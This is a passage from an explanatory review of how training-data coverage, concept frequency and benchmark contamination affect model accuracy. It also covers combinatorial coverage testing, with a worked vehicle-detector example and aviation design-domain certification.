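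The researchers then built a test set, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, because the concepts include species such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with their relatives.

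### Pairs of concepts

Two familiar objects can still form an unfamiliar pair. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = ln(p(both) / (p(first) × p(second)))

Suppose "broom" appears in 1,000 of a million captions and "kitchen" in 20,000. If the words were unrelated, about 20 captions would contain both. If 200 do, the PMI is ln(200/20), or about 2.3, and if only two do, it is about −2.3.

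Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs of concepts, each pair including an object that CLIP had to name. The CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8).

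The program that generated the images may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, and still found a 10-point gap. Training CLIP further on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated images, so the model had not learned a general way to handle unusual pairs. The gap could also arise either because unusual pairs confuse CLIP or because familiar pairs help it, as a dustpan might help it recognize a broom.

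Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They selected real photographs whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together. CLIP matched captions to these photographs about as well as it did for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the individual objects' training frequencies predicted its success. For objects with 10,000 and 100 training images, that mean is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, so one rare object lowers the prediction considerably.

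The two results are compatible for two reasons. A second object helps identify a photograph in a search, but it competes with the right answer when CLIP has to name one object. Wiedemer and colleagues also count a photograph of four objects as new if no training image contains all four, even if every pair is common, so such a photograph may be uncovered only at t = 4. Qu and Xie's test of pairs is therefore stricter and gives better reason to expect errors on unusual pairs.

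### Retraining CLIP without similar images

CLIP does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of objects, while models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly. Similarity between training and test images could explain this, because the training dataset LAION contains many drawings, including near duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by removing from LAION the images similar to test images and retraining CLIP.

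CLIP's accuracy was closely related to the distance from the nearest training image. It classified about 35% of the drawings without a close match correctly, compared with 69% of those with duplicates. To find out how much of its success depended on close matches, the researchers took these steps:

1. For each test drawing, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the drawing than that one.
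3. Train CLIP from scratch on the rest and test it on the drawings.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14% of the drawings right. CLIP's advantage over such a model was therefore about 36 percentage points, and removing the close matches reduced it by only 5 points. The relation between accuracy and distance had suggested a much larger effect.

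The result rules out close matches as the main explanation, but not broader similarity, because the removal left many drawings of other objects in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) later trained a classifier to tell photographs from *renditions* such as drawings and paintings. They found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the earlier study's reduced training set. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as natural, and compared it with models trained on the same number of images of other kinds.

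| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were removed from the training data. The classifier probably missed a few renditions, so the true loss may be larger. According to the later study, this result directly challenges the earlier conclusion.

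The results are consistent if CLIP needs drawings in general more than it needs drawings of the particular object. Removing close matches to a drawn dog leaves drawn cats and photographed dogs, which CLIP may be able to combine. Removing all renditions takes that style out of the training data, and CLIP can't make up for its absence by recombining what remains. Neither study tested this directly, which would require removing every drawing of a dog, even those unlike the test images, while keeping the other drawings.

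### Copied items, similar examples and general skill

A test item that occurs in the training data has a distance of zero from them. Researchers call this *contamination*. High accuracy on a language-model benchmark can come from copied items, from many similar examples or from a more general skill, and these have different effects on other tests:

| Source of a high score | New items of the same kind | Related benchmarks |
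|---|---|---|
| Copied items | Low | Low |
| Many similar examples | High | Low |
| General skill | High | High |

Developers usually look for copies of test items in training data by searching for shared text, such as a sequence of 13 words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked instead for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model to solve it. They searched the published data of Olmo 3 for the texts closest in meaning to each item and used another language model to judge the matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

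The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but that is doubtful for CodeForces. The judge checked 100 candidates per problem, so if it wrongly flagged only 1.4% of them, 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none had one. In a check against human labels, the false alarm rate was at most 5.5%, though a second model then rechecked the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is more secure because about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates.

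Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and testing it on both halves. The table includes MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The related benchmarks are TrueDetective for MuSR and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Further training | Items with duplicates | Other items | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
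| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | Similar text, no duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on duplicates of some MuSR puzzles raised accuracy by about 20 points on all the puzzles, as we would expect if the model had learned this type of puzzle. Exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly helped on those same tasks, which looks like memorization. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, so the model seems to have learned something more general. Similar text without duplicates hardly helped on either benchmark. Training text that is close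 in meaning to the test is therefore not enough if it doesn't show how to solve the task.

The evidence that the gains on MuSR are limited to MuSR is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, where an improvement might not have been detectable. Some of the gain may also come from imitating the reasoning of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the worked solutions for the duplicates.

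In another experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR puzzles, using four duplicates per puzzle. Compared with training on ordinary examples alone, this raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 and two Qwen models by 10 to 11 points on puzzles that had no duplicates in the training data. The researchers had estimated the rate of four per puzzle from MBPP. But MBPP contains common exercises, such as flattening a nested list, so most benchmarks probably have fewer natural duplicates.

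*Nothing from Something* (2026) varies frequency directly by changing how many training examples involve the number zero. A small language model pre-trained on filtered web text learned from about 10,000 further examples. When 64 of these involved zero, the model solved more than 60% of new problems involving zero, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. A model without pre-training consistently needed more examples, so the number needed can depend on what a model already knows.

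The effect of frequency can also change during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models learning to compare people's birth years went through an early phase in which name frequency strongly affected their answers. When some names were much more common than others in the synthetic training data, this phase lasted until around step 1,000. It was weaker when all names were equally common.

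*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) finds that correct answers from SmolLM2, a small open model, can also lie far from any training text on some kinds of task. This is evidence against copying, but the distance is measured from the answer, not the question. The model could still have trained on many questions of the same type and phrased its answer in a new way.

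### When the training data are secret

When a training corpus is secret, researchers can use a public one from a similar source instead. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in LAION-400M correlated at 0.63 to 0.76 with those in three other collections. Qu and Xie used LAION's counts to study a version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. This version was built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret. Its gap between common and rare pairings was 10 points on one benchmark and 13 on another, compared with 15 on both for a version built on LAION.

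This is good evidence that public counts can identify weak areas of a closed model. But LAION may be an unusually good substitute, because its creators designed it to resemble OpenAI's collection and used CLIP to filter it. Researchers also can't tell from a public corpus whether a particular test item was in the undisclosed one.

Testers can also use items written after the model's training data ended. If the cut-off date is right, and no later training included the items, the model can't have memorized them, but it may have learned from thousands of similar ones. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), the forecasting model TimesFM had trained mainly on numbers of visits to Wikipedia pages up to late 2023. The test data began in 2026 but included the same kind of numbers. TimesFM had an advantage over other models on the Wikipedia data and nowhere else. Every model forecast the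 same series, so the advantage can't be explained by the Wikipedia data being easier to predict. The paper still presents overlap with the training data as a hypothesis, since nobody retrained the model without Wikipedia.

A drop in accuracy on items published after a model's training cut-off suggests memorization, but the newer items may just be harder. Comparing models with different cut-off dates helps distinguish these explanations. If one model's data end in June and another's in December, and only the first does worse on items from July to December, greater difficulty is an unlikely cause.

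A tester can rewrite old items, for example by changing the names and numbers, to see whether a model depends on their exact wording. If accuracy falls and the new versions are no harder, it probably does. The tester can check the difficulty by giving both versions to an open model whose training data contain neither. Even if the tested model's accuracy stays the same, its score may depend on similar examples in its training data. After training on exact copies of half the MuSR puzzles, Olmo 3 did just as well on the other half, so rewritten puzzles would probably not have exposed the contamination.

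Tests built from unlikely combinations make it improbable that the training data contain either copies or close equivalents of the test problems. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested language models on simple problems about randomly generated languages. The models did worse than n-gram models, which only count short sequences of symbols. Since such a simple method did better, the problems' complexity is unlikely to explain the failure, and their novelty is a more plausible explanation. The study dates from January 2025, so it doesn't show how current models would do.

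*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) compares logic problems that use familiar operators with ones that use unfamiliar operators. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap grew from 11 points with five steps of reasoning to 28 points with eight or nine. Two closed models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, stayed nearly perfect on problems of six to ten steps. This is good evidence that they could apply the rules without having memorized the problems, although it doesn't show how many similar problems they had trained on. Llama's errors are harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar operator may also be harder to apply.

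## How do the results guide testing, data collection and deployment?

Coverage can help testers decide which conditions to test and which data to collect. But the decision to use a model should rest on its measured accuracy in each condition, because some missing combinations do no harm and models make many of their errors on combinations that are in the training data. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) give an overview of the uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine-learning system.

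### A worked example

Suppose a road authority wants to use a vehicle detector with its roadside cameras. Its testers describe each image by four factors:

- time: day, dusk or night
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- place: city, motorway or countryside
- camera: low or high

All the motorway cameras are high, so the pair "motorway, low" cannot occur. That leaves 44 pairs and 45 combinations of all four factors. The authority requires at least 90% accuracy in every pair, based on how much harm an error would do.

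The testers then measure coverage. The 20,000 training images contain 42 of the 44 pairs, so CC is 95%. The missing pairs are snow at night and snow on motorways. Rain at night appears in only 60 images.

Next they build a test set. If 1% of the cameras' images show snowy nights, a random sample of 2,700 would contain about 27, which is too few. A *covering array* is a list of tests that contains every possible t-way interaction at least once. For this detector, nine scenes cover all 44 pairs:

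| Time | Weather | Place | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | City | Low |
| Day | Rain | Countryside | Low |
| Day | Snow | Motorway | High |
| Dusk | Dry | Countryside | High |
| Dusk | Rain | Motorway | High |
| Dusk | Snow | City | Low |
| Night | Dry | Motorway | High |
| Night | Rain | City | High |
| Night | Snow | Countryside | Low |

Testing pairs instead of full combinations saves more tests as the number of factors grows. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of ten settings with two values each, where 12 tests cover every pair but covering every full combination takes 1,024. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

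One image per scene covers every pair but gives almost no information about accuracy, so the testers set a minimum of 200 images per pair. A pair passes if the lower limit of its Wilson interval is at least 90%. With fewer than 35 images, a pair could not pass even without errors. With 200, it passes if the detector makes at most 11 errors. A detector with a true accuracy of 97% would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would pass about 2% of the time.

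The testers collect at least 300 images per pair of conditions, in case they have to set some aside later. They spread 2,700 images over all 45 combinations, with 100 images of each motorway combination and 50 of each of the others. Photographing each of the nine scenes in the covering array 300 times would take the same number of images, but every rainy night image would then show a city from a high camera, and any of these conditions could explain a poor result. A covering array is more useful when each scene is expensive to set up, for example on a test track.

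A covering array's guarantee depends on how testers divide conditions into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. If "heavy rain" is one value of weather, covering all pairs requires an image of heavy rain at night. If the kind of weather and its intensity are separate factors, a test set can cover the pairs "rain, night", "heavy, night" and "heavy, rain" without any image of heavy rain at night. *M³-Test* therefore judges a test set by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

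Some combinations may have no real images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes LV-CIT, a method that builds composite images from known objects until every combination of labels appears. Realistic snow at night is harder to produce than a composite of two objects, so success on artificial images would be weak evidence for using the detector in those conditions.

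### From results to a decision

The detector gets the following results:

| Test images | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2,200 | 2,132 | 96.9% |
| Uncovered | 500 | 389 | 77.8% |
| All | 2,700 | 2,521 | 93.4% |

The worst pair is snow at night, with 195 of 300 correct (65%). Those images also belong to 15 other pairs, such as "night, city" and "snow, high", and lower their scores. The testers exclude them and recalculate the other pairs' scores. The score for snow on motorways rises from 259 of 300 (86%) to 194 of 200 (97%), so only one of the two coverage gaps reduces accuracy. Every other pair now passes except rain at night, which has 279 of 300 correct (93%) and an interval from 89.5% to 95.4%.

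The testers apply this rule to each pair:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Lower limit at least 90% | Use the detector |
| Upper limit below 90% | Don't use it; consider collecting training data |
| Interval includes 90% | Don't use it yet; collect more test images |
| Fewer than 200 test images | Treat the pair as untested and don't use it |

The authority can use the detector except in snow or rain at night. For rainy nights, the testers collect another 300 test images. If accuracy stays at 93%, the lower limit rises to 90.7% and the pair passes. They should choose the number of extra images beforehand, because a weak pair will eventually pass by luck if they keep testing it.

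The training set contains no images of snowy nights, so adding some is worth trying. If accuracy on these images stays low after that, a better camera may help more.

A detector has to pass all 44 pairs to be approved for all conditions. Any pair with a true accuracy below 90% would have to pass by luck, so the testers don't need to correct for multiple tests to avoid approving a bad detector. But a good detector may well miss the limit on at least one pair. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of missing the limit, at least one would miss it 59% of the time. This is why the rule calls for more test images when a result is uncertain.

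The overall score of 93.4% doesn't predict accuracy in deployment, because snowy nights make up 11% of the test set. If deployment images were 1% snowy nights, 4% rainy nights, and 2% snow on motorways by day or at dusk, the expected accuracy would be 97.0%.

### Choosing training data by coverage

In *ATTL* (2021), Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues tested targeted data collection on the California aircraft images. Their network, trained on the Southern images, classified 92.2% of the Northern ones correctly. They then trained again after adding every Northern image that contained a t-way interaction missing from the Southern images. For comparison, they instead added the same number of Northern images chosen at random. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs.

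| t | Interactions counted | Images added | Chosen by coverage | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only those with the label | 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 3 | All | 240 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| 4 | Only those with the label | 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 4 | All | 758 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| 5 | Only those with the label | 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

(The 2020 slides on the same images gave 146 images for t = 5, so the two counts disagree.)

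Images chosen by coverage gave higher accuracy in every row, and 395 of them did better than 879 random ones. However, the researchers tested each model on the Northern images left out of its training set. Choosing by coverage therefore removed all the images with missing interactions from the test, while choosing at random left most of them in.

This could explain the whole difference. In the last row, about 808 images with missing interactions would have remained in the test set for the model trained on random images. If that model misclassified 14% of them, the two models were equally accurate on everything else. For the same to be true in the row with 395 images, it would have had to misclassify about 47% of the images with missing interactions. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differ and take the gap in accuracy as a sign that the removed images were hard. If so,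 the gap is weak evidence that training on those images helps more than training on random ones. To test whether it does, a tester would have to set aside one test set for both models before choosing any training images.

The interaction counts also included the label, so someone had to label all 10,849 Northern images before the researchers could choose 395 of them. The method reduced the number of images added to training but not the amount of labelling.

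In *Targeted Transfer Learning* (2024), Ahamed, Islam and Shetty chose additional training images by their distance from the original training data. They trained a network on 30,000 handwritten digits, then adapted its last layer to recognize clothing, and it reached 71.6% accuracy. Replacing 3,000 of the digits with clothing images from the three classes farthest from the digits raised accuracy to 78.3%, while using images from the three nearest classes raised it to only 74.6%. They call the nearest-class images a random selection, but a random draw from all ten classes might have done better.

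### When targeted data don't help

The digit experiments by Cody and colleagues show that choosing only uncovered images can fail. The researchers took the network trained on upright digits and *fine-tuned* it (continued its training) on digits rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Fine-tuning on uncovered images alone did not improve its accuracy. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample made the network learn more slowly and lowered its highest accuracy. But adding images from any region of the autoencoder's map that contained an uncovered image helped.

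Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images are scattered odd cases, and that fitting them distorts the network's boundaries between digits. An uneven mix of digits might have the same effect.

The success of sampling by region is harder to interpret. At these angles, 78% to 86% of all images came from such regions, so the added images were close to a random sample. They also seem to have been added to the original random sample, in which case the network may have improved simply because it had more data.

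The wider range of training angles also improved overall accuracy on digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, as the table shows.

| Training angles | Training images | Uncovered test images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,000 | 1,337 | 75% | 30% |
| 0°, 15° and 30° | 12,000 | 232 | 85% | 23% |

Overall accuracy was about 73% for the narrower training set and 85% for the wider one. Better coverage explains little of this difference, since the network trained on the narrower set would have gained only 2 points if it had done as well on uncovered images as on covered ones. The wider set had a third more images. It included 4,000 images of digits at 30 degrees, which were apparently in the test set too, because the study tested on all 10,000 of its images at that angle.

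### Choosing what to label

*Active learning* means choosing which unlabelled samples to label next. A common method picks the samples the model is least certain about, but those may not suit a different model later. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* tries to solve this by giving each sample a *coverage density*. Each interaction of size t that appears in the sample but not in the labelled data adds 1/t to this score, for t from 1 to 6. A sample with two missing pairs and four missing 3-way interactions scores 2/2 + 4/3, or 2.33. One version picks the samples with the highest coverage density, and another picks those with the highest product of coverage density and model uncertainty.

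The researchers used a random forest to choose which samples to label from six public data sets, then reused the labels to train a decision tree and a support vector machine. The table gives each method's median score for performance over the whole labelling process, scaled so that the worst method on each data set scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Method | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
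|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Coverage | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty × coverage | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Coverage alone did worse than random choice for two of the three models, while the combined method did best for both new models. But this scale exaggerates small differences. In the eight cases where changing the model clearly improved performance, the combined method beat random choice by only 0.1% to 6.3%. The researchers ran each experiment three times on the same split of the data, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

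For the vehicle detector, these results support collecting snowy-night images from many places and at both camera heights, then mixing them with ordinary training images. The testers can add the images in batches and stop when accuracy on a fixed test set levels off. In *ATTL*, the first 150 images chosen by coverage raised accuracy by 2.0 points, but 879 images raised it by only 4.9 points.

### Operational design domains in aviation

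Aviation engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its *operational design domain* (ODD). The ODD is a claim made in advance, so certification requires evidence that the whole ODD falls within the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions where tests have established how well the model performs.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system used during take-off. Its operational design domain includes altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. The rest of the system has to handle airports below sea level in another way.

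The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole ODD but doesn't prescribe how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method:

1. Combine related parameters where this hides no important difference.
2. Work out which parameters depend on one another.
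3. Remove combinations that are impossible or don't matter for safety.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more.
5. Count the combinations that the tests contain, and turn the missing ones into new tests.

They require every remaining combination of all the parameters, not just every pair. Their example is VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables:

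| Variable | Bins at first | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb or descent rate | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The researchers then used physics to remove more combinations. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and that their own climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, so with τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters is

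100 + 53.3 × τ feet, up to a maximum of 1,500 feet

With 10 seconds left, for example, they ignored differences above 633 feet. They also removed cases where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than before.

Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these contained only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6%). The researchers had not designed those simulations for coverage. A large data set can therefore contain very little of a domain, and researchers can use the list of 74,415 missing combinations to choose what to simulate next.

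Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction keeps every combination that matters for safety, but that claim depends on their assumptions. Most of the reduction came from giving two variables a single bin each. The previous advice is an input to the system, so the system could respond correctly after one piece of advice and wrongly after another, and the coverage figure would be the same. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the system doesn't advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, which is one of the faults that testing should detect.

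A combination counts as covered after a single simulation. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't show that the system behaved correctly. Testing each of the 76,416 combinations 200 times would take about 15.3 million simulations, which may be practical for a simple simulator but not for photographs.

### Factors nobody recorded

The main objection to all these procedures is that full coverage of the chosen factors gives no information about the others. The vehicle detector could pass all 44 pairs and still fail under a new kind of street light. Retraining without particular values can show which recorded factors matter, but not whether an unrecorded one does.

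Kaakai and colleagues describe how this could happen with the take-off model. Its ODD lists only altitude and speed, but air temperature also affects the Mach number. On a warm day, the model might receive an input that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions, and respond wrongly. They call such inputs *novelty* data and warn that monitoring during operation may not detect them, because if the system could recognize them, the engineers would already have included temperature in the ODD.

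Testers should monitor results as well as inputs, and revise the list of factors when it doesn't explain the results. Suppose the detector got 97% of dry night images right in testing. After deployment, the authority labels a random sample of 200 such images and finds 180 (90%) correct, with an interval from 85% to 93%. None of the four factors explains the drop, so someone looks at the 20 errors and finds that most come from streets with new lights. The testers add street lighting as a fifth factor, measure coverage again and restrict the detector's use on those streets until it passes testing there.

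Operating experience can also show that a factor's range is too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often take off faster than Mach 0.4, so in the example by Kaakai and colleagues, engineers would have to extend the range to Mach 0.5 or exclude those aircraft.

Monitoring only partly answers the objection, because it reveals a missing factor only after the model has made errors. That may be acceptable for counting cars, but not for avoiding collisions. Kaakai and colleagues therefore recommend identifying the parameters carefully before deployment. They also recommend safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause of an error, such as checking that the model's output is within a plausible range and switching to another system if it isn't. These checks can't catch a wrong output that looks plausible. Measuring distance from the training images may help catch such errors, and it doesn't require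 a list of factors.
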